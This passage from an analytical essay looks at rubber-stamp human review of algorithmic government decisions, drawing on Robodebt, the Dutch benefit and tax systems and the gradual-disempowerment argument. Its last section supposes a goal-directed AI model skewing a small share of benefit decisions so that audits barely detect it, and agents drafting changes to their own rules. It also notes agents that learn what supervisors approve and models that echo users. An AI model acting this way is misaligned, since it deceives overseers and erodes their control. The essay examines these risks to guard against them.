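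Niu also looks for the pattern in modern data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu expects a highly digital administration to deal with its failures internally, so that fewer become public. The analysis compares each country's score for online public services, on an index from 0 to 1, with whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, recorded any incident there the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the score was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident.

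This evidence is thin because the analysis has only 80 country-years and its main result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second version reaches the 5 per cent level but excludes four of the ten countries because their record never changed from year to year. Digital services also made no clear difference to the number of incidents per head. Niu concedes that the data cannot rule out the simplest explanation, which is that digital administrations are safer. The database also includes failures by private companies, which government services such as online tax forms are unlikely to hide. Even strong evidence that failures had become less visible would not show that officials had lost control.

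Niu's use of recent scandals has a similar weakness. In Niu's account of Robodebt, the automated system shielded the Cabinet from the policy's effects. The Royal Commission found that people had done much of the shielding, by not mentioning income averaging in a Cabinet submission and by withholding legal advice.

### Whether the people who write the rules do

Someone has to set the rules that software follows, which suggests that power has moved from the official to the designer. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced such a shift in the Dutch office that awarded student grants in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*.

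Officials at the office once had great freedom. They knew many of the students, telephoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave women less, reasoning that they could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could afford to study without a grant.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Each task the office automated forced it to standardise the step before it. To print decisions from templates, staff had to define categories of decision, and those categories determined what information to collect. By the early 1980s, officials still had formal responsibility for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the whole assessment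 in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

In this history, rubber-stamp review was a step toward full automation. Once officials accept nearly every algorithmic decision, a manager can argue that removing them will change nothing, which is true in most cases.

Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. Its designers, lawyers and IT specialists must decide what vague terms mean when they turn statutes into code, and their choices can affect far more people than any one official's. The grant office's programmers, for instance, adopted one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and the system applied it until an administrative court rejected it. One advantage of this form of government is that a program cannot look out of the window to see who came by car. Research that Bovens and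 Zouridis cite also found that decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and handled some 90 per cent of 11 million annual tax returns. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and regularly suggests improvements. The developers have no formal decision-making power, and a manager or minister must approve each change, but in practice the developers steer much of the work. This is the same gap between formal and real authority at a higher level, with a manager in the official's place.

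The designers' control is also limited. Zouridis and colleagues found that the decision rules in the child benefit and tax systems were "virtually untraceable". Staff had added to the programs for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. Such a system applies rules that no single person wrote and that nobody can state.

Officials can also keep some power by choosing what to enter, as the Polish clerks did when they picked questionnaire answers to suit the job seeker. Zouridis and colleagues cite Dutch research that found discretion was hidden in daily practice rather than transferred to system designers.

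An algorithm's designers have the most control where officials rubber-stamp its results, and can lose that control where officials may openly change them. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the person who chooses an algorithm from the person who approves each result. For example, a minister might pick an algorithm that gives more training places to unemployed women, and regional advisers might then give many of those places to men. The minister's policy would fail even though the algorithm worked as intended. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that such changes can matter even if reviewers may change only a small share of cases, because the best algorithm for the minister may depend on which cases those are.

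### Whether nobody rules and the reviewer takes the blame

Perhaps control has become so scattered that nobody holds it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. She describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the machine did. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash and protect the driver. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

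Wagner's quasi-automation, in which a person rubber-stamps an automated result, creates the same risk. An agency that keeps a reviewer to take the blame benefits even if the reviewer doesn't really check the result, because the reviewer's name is still on the file.

This theory conflicts with another common explanation of rubber-stamping, that approval protects the official. Reviewers who took the blame for every error they let through would have a strong reason to check. Niu relies on both ideas, describing the reviewer as someone who absorbs liability but can also excuse a mistake by pointing to an advanced tool. Both can be true if outsiders blame the person who signed but, inside the office, approving a bad result is still safer than overruling a good one.

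The best-documented government cases support the theory only in part. After Robodebt, the formal findings of wrongdoing were against senior officials, and the Dutch childcare scandal brought down a government. The staff who processed the files did not take most of the blame in either case. But both scandals led to long public inquiries with access to internal records. When an error harms one person and nobody investigates the system, the reviewer's name may be the only one the complainant sees, though nobody has counted how often that happens.

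Officials may still have control over an algorithm's decisions when an agency blames the wrong person for them. For example, the agency might blame a clerk even though a manager could have changed the rule behind the decision.

### Who could change the result, the rule or the system

The three accounts are easier to compare if we ask, for each case, who could change a single result, change the rule behind it, or switch the system off.

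| Case | Change one result | Change the rule | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Tribunal members, or officers if the person sent payslips | Ministers and the department | The government, which stopped after litigation |
| Dutch childcare risk model | The official who received the claim | The benefits office, by retraining the model | The benefits office, which did so in 2020 |
| Aged care assessments | Nobody, unless an answer in the assessment was wrong | The government or parliament | The government or parliament |
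| Lavender, as the officers described it | The officer who approved the target | The army, by moving the threshold | The army |
| Allegheny hotline | The call worker, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | The county | The county |

In every case in the table, people could change the rule and stop the system, so none was an algocracy in the strong sense, with the software in charge. The lowest-level officials were figureheads in some cases, but the people above them were not, so the view that the rule-makers are in charge fits best.

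An unused power makes little difference, though. Ministers need information as much as officials do. They could have ended Robodebt on any day of its four years, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms their $E$ was low, partly because subordinates kept the relevant facts from them. The Dutch benefits office could retrain its model at will, but it had not documented the early training rounds, so it could not fully account for what it had built.

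Switching a system off also gets harder as an agency comes to depend on it. Computers now decide 9.9 million Dutch tax returns a year. Assessing them by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 1.65 million hours, or about 1,000 full-time staff. Stopping the system would also disrupt other public bodies, which use the official income fixed by the tax decision to work out means-tested support. Zouridis and colleagues note that a breakdown in one organisation can halt the work of another. A minister who may legally stop the system but has no staff to do its work has lost some real authority over it.

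The same connections make individual decisions harder to correct. The Dutch systems record a decision as a short code that other agencies copy. If an official later withdraws the decision, staff may be unable to delete the code and can then only add a note that it is wrong.

### Officials signed unread papers long before computers

Sceptics can fairly object that officials acting as figureheads is nothing new, and that government would stop if nobody could sign a document on trust. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president controls only a few of the decisions made in the president's name. In the old Dutch grant office, supervisors had to sign their officials' decisions and cannot have studied every one.

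But a supervisor who signed without reading was relying on an official who had considered the case and had often met or telephoned the student. When software prepares the decision, the supervisor's signature may be the only human involvement, and then nobody has considered the case.

A human drafter can also object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns about Robodebt as far as the head of her department. She failed, but the averaging software could not have raised concerns at all. Staff also talk to each other, refuse orders, leak documents and give evidence to inquiries. This gives some protection to an official who signs a colleague's paper without reading it, even if the official never thinks about it.

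Learned models make the second column of the table harder to fill in. A minister can read an averaging rule and order staff to delete it. The owners of a learned model choose its training data and its target, but they cannot write down everything it will do. To change its behaviour, they retrain it and then have to test whether other results have changed too. This is a difference of degree, since nobody could read the rules in the old Dutch tax programs either. The owners of a learned model can still change its threshold or stop using it.

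Niu cites research from 2023 that found language models trained to win human approval agreed with views their users had stated, even when those views were wrong. This complicates a remedy suggested by the experiments, in which officials form their own opinion before they see the system's. If an official types that opinion into the system, the system may repeat it, and the agreement would look like confirmation. The official should therefore record the opinion where the model cannot read it.

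Officials are less able to follow the work of software agents, which carry out a task over many steps, and may see only the agent's summary of what it did. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a rubber stamp can satisfy any oversight that requires only a person's approval. An agent that learns from approval may also learn what its supervisor accepts rather than what the task requires. When agents supervise other agents under a person, these small gaps add up. If each of four layers passed on 95 per cent of what the person wanted, and the losses were independent, the finished work would reflect only about 81 per cent of it.

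Lumbroso proposes that every important choice carry a record of what would have changed it. An agent might write that it refused a claim because the file had no payslip for March, and would have approved it with one. Someone else could then add a payslip and see whether the decision changes. This is a better test than reading an explanation, because a fluent but false reason would fail it. Lumbroso's examples come from his own software projects and have no comparison group, so it is unclear whether a benefits office could work this way.

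Niu suggests a similar record for evidence. The system would list the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each, so that an auditor could see whether it regularly dropped certain kinds of evidence, such as medical letters. Busy officials would probably skip this list too, so its value depends on having an auditor whose job is to check it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of reasoning from offices to whole societies. They argue that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all withhold their cooperation. If AI does their work better and more cheaply, the state needs them less, and organisations that still keep people in the process are at a competitive disadvantage.

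The losses reinforce each other. People who earn less have less money to influence politics, and a government funded by automated companies has less reason to listen to voters. Laws that might protect people's incomes then become harder to pass. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose the ability to steer its institutions this way, without any AI planning it or any single moment of takeover.

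Rubber-stamp review is a small example of the first stage. A government that wants to carry out a bad policy normally needs the cooperation of officials who could refuse. If an official only approves what software has prepared, the government can replace that official without losing any work, so a refusal has little effect. A figurehead is also less likely to refuse, because they have seen too little of the cases to know that something is wrong.

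One objection to the wider argument is that AI systems that do what people want could help them keep control. A citizen could ask an AI adviser whether a proposed law would weaken voters, and a minister could have one read the files that nobody else has time for. This might well raise a principal's $E$ easily, while the figurehead argument depends on $E$ being hard to raise. The reply is that the minister would have to check the adviser, and that good advice to individuals does not remove the competition between them. AI advisers may truthfully tell two states that automating their armies and offices will weaken their citizens, and each state may still do it for fear of the other.

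Another objection is that people's legal powers do not depend on their usefulness. Pensioners keep their votes and property after they stop working, and governments pay close attention to them. This is good evidence against the claim that influence must follow labour. It is less reassuring about a society in which nearly everyone has stopped working, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and so have reason to defend pensions.

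The government cases in the table bear on only part of this dispute. Officials lost control over individual decisions, as the argument predicts, and it took years for anybody to act. But courts, journalists, tribunals and a few stubborn employees got Robodebt stopped, and the Dutch office withdrew its model. Those recoveries count against the idea that losing control of individual decisions leads by itself to losing control of the rules. The cases also involved narrow tools, in countries where plenty of people still knew how to do the work without them.

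### What an AI with aims would gain

The argument so far concerns systems without goals. If a model used in government did have goals, and these differed from its owners', existing rubber-stamp arrangements would give it a useful position. Its outputs would take legal effect under an official's name, and few people would read the files. One model could also sway decisions in the same direction in every office that used it, which no corrupt clerk could do.

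Small changes in a model's decisions would be hard to detect. Suppose a benefits model decides a million cases a year, gets 2 per cent wrong by honest mistake, and begins to skew another 1 per cent. Reviewers who catch 5 per cent of errors would correct about 500 of the 10,000 skewed cases, and those would look like ordinary mistakes. An auditor who checked 500 random approvals would expect to find about 15 wrong instead of 10, but would find 15 or more about one time in twelve even if the model had skewed nothing. A larger sample would reveal the change, and so might a comparison between groups of claimants if the model favoured one of them.

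The same model would still lack most of the powers needed to govern. A tool that assigns one of eight levels of home care can treat people unfairly, but it cannot hire staff, move money to an account it selects or give orders to the police. It controls only single results, the first column of the table. It cannot rewrite its own rule or prevent its owners from switching it off, and people harmed by its decisions can still go to court. Dependence on a system makes it hard to stop, which would protect it for a time whether or not it was harmful.

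AI agents that can send messages, make payments and edit software would have more ways to act than a system that only fills in a score. The most important change would come at agencies like the one for traffic fines, where developers propose small improvements and managers approve them. If agents wrote those proposals, and managers approved them as readily as the grant officials once pressed their button, the system would be shaping its own rules with a person's signature on each change. An agency can guard against this by having people who did not prepare a change test it before a manager signs. It can also practise switching the system off for a day, while it still has staff who know how to decide a case by hand.
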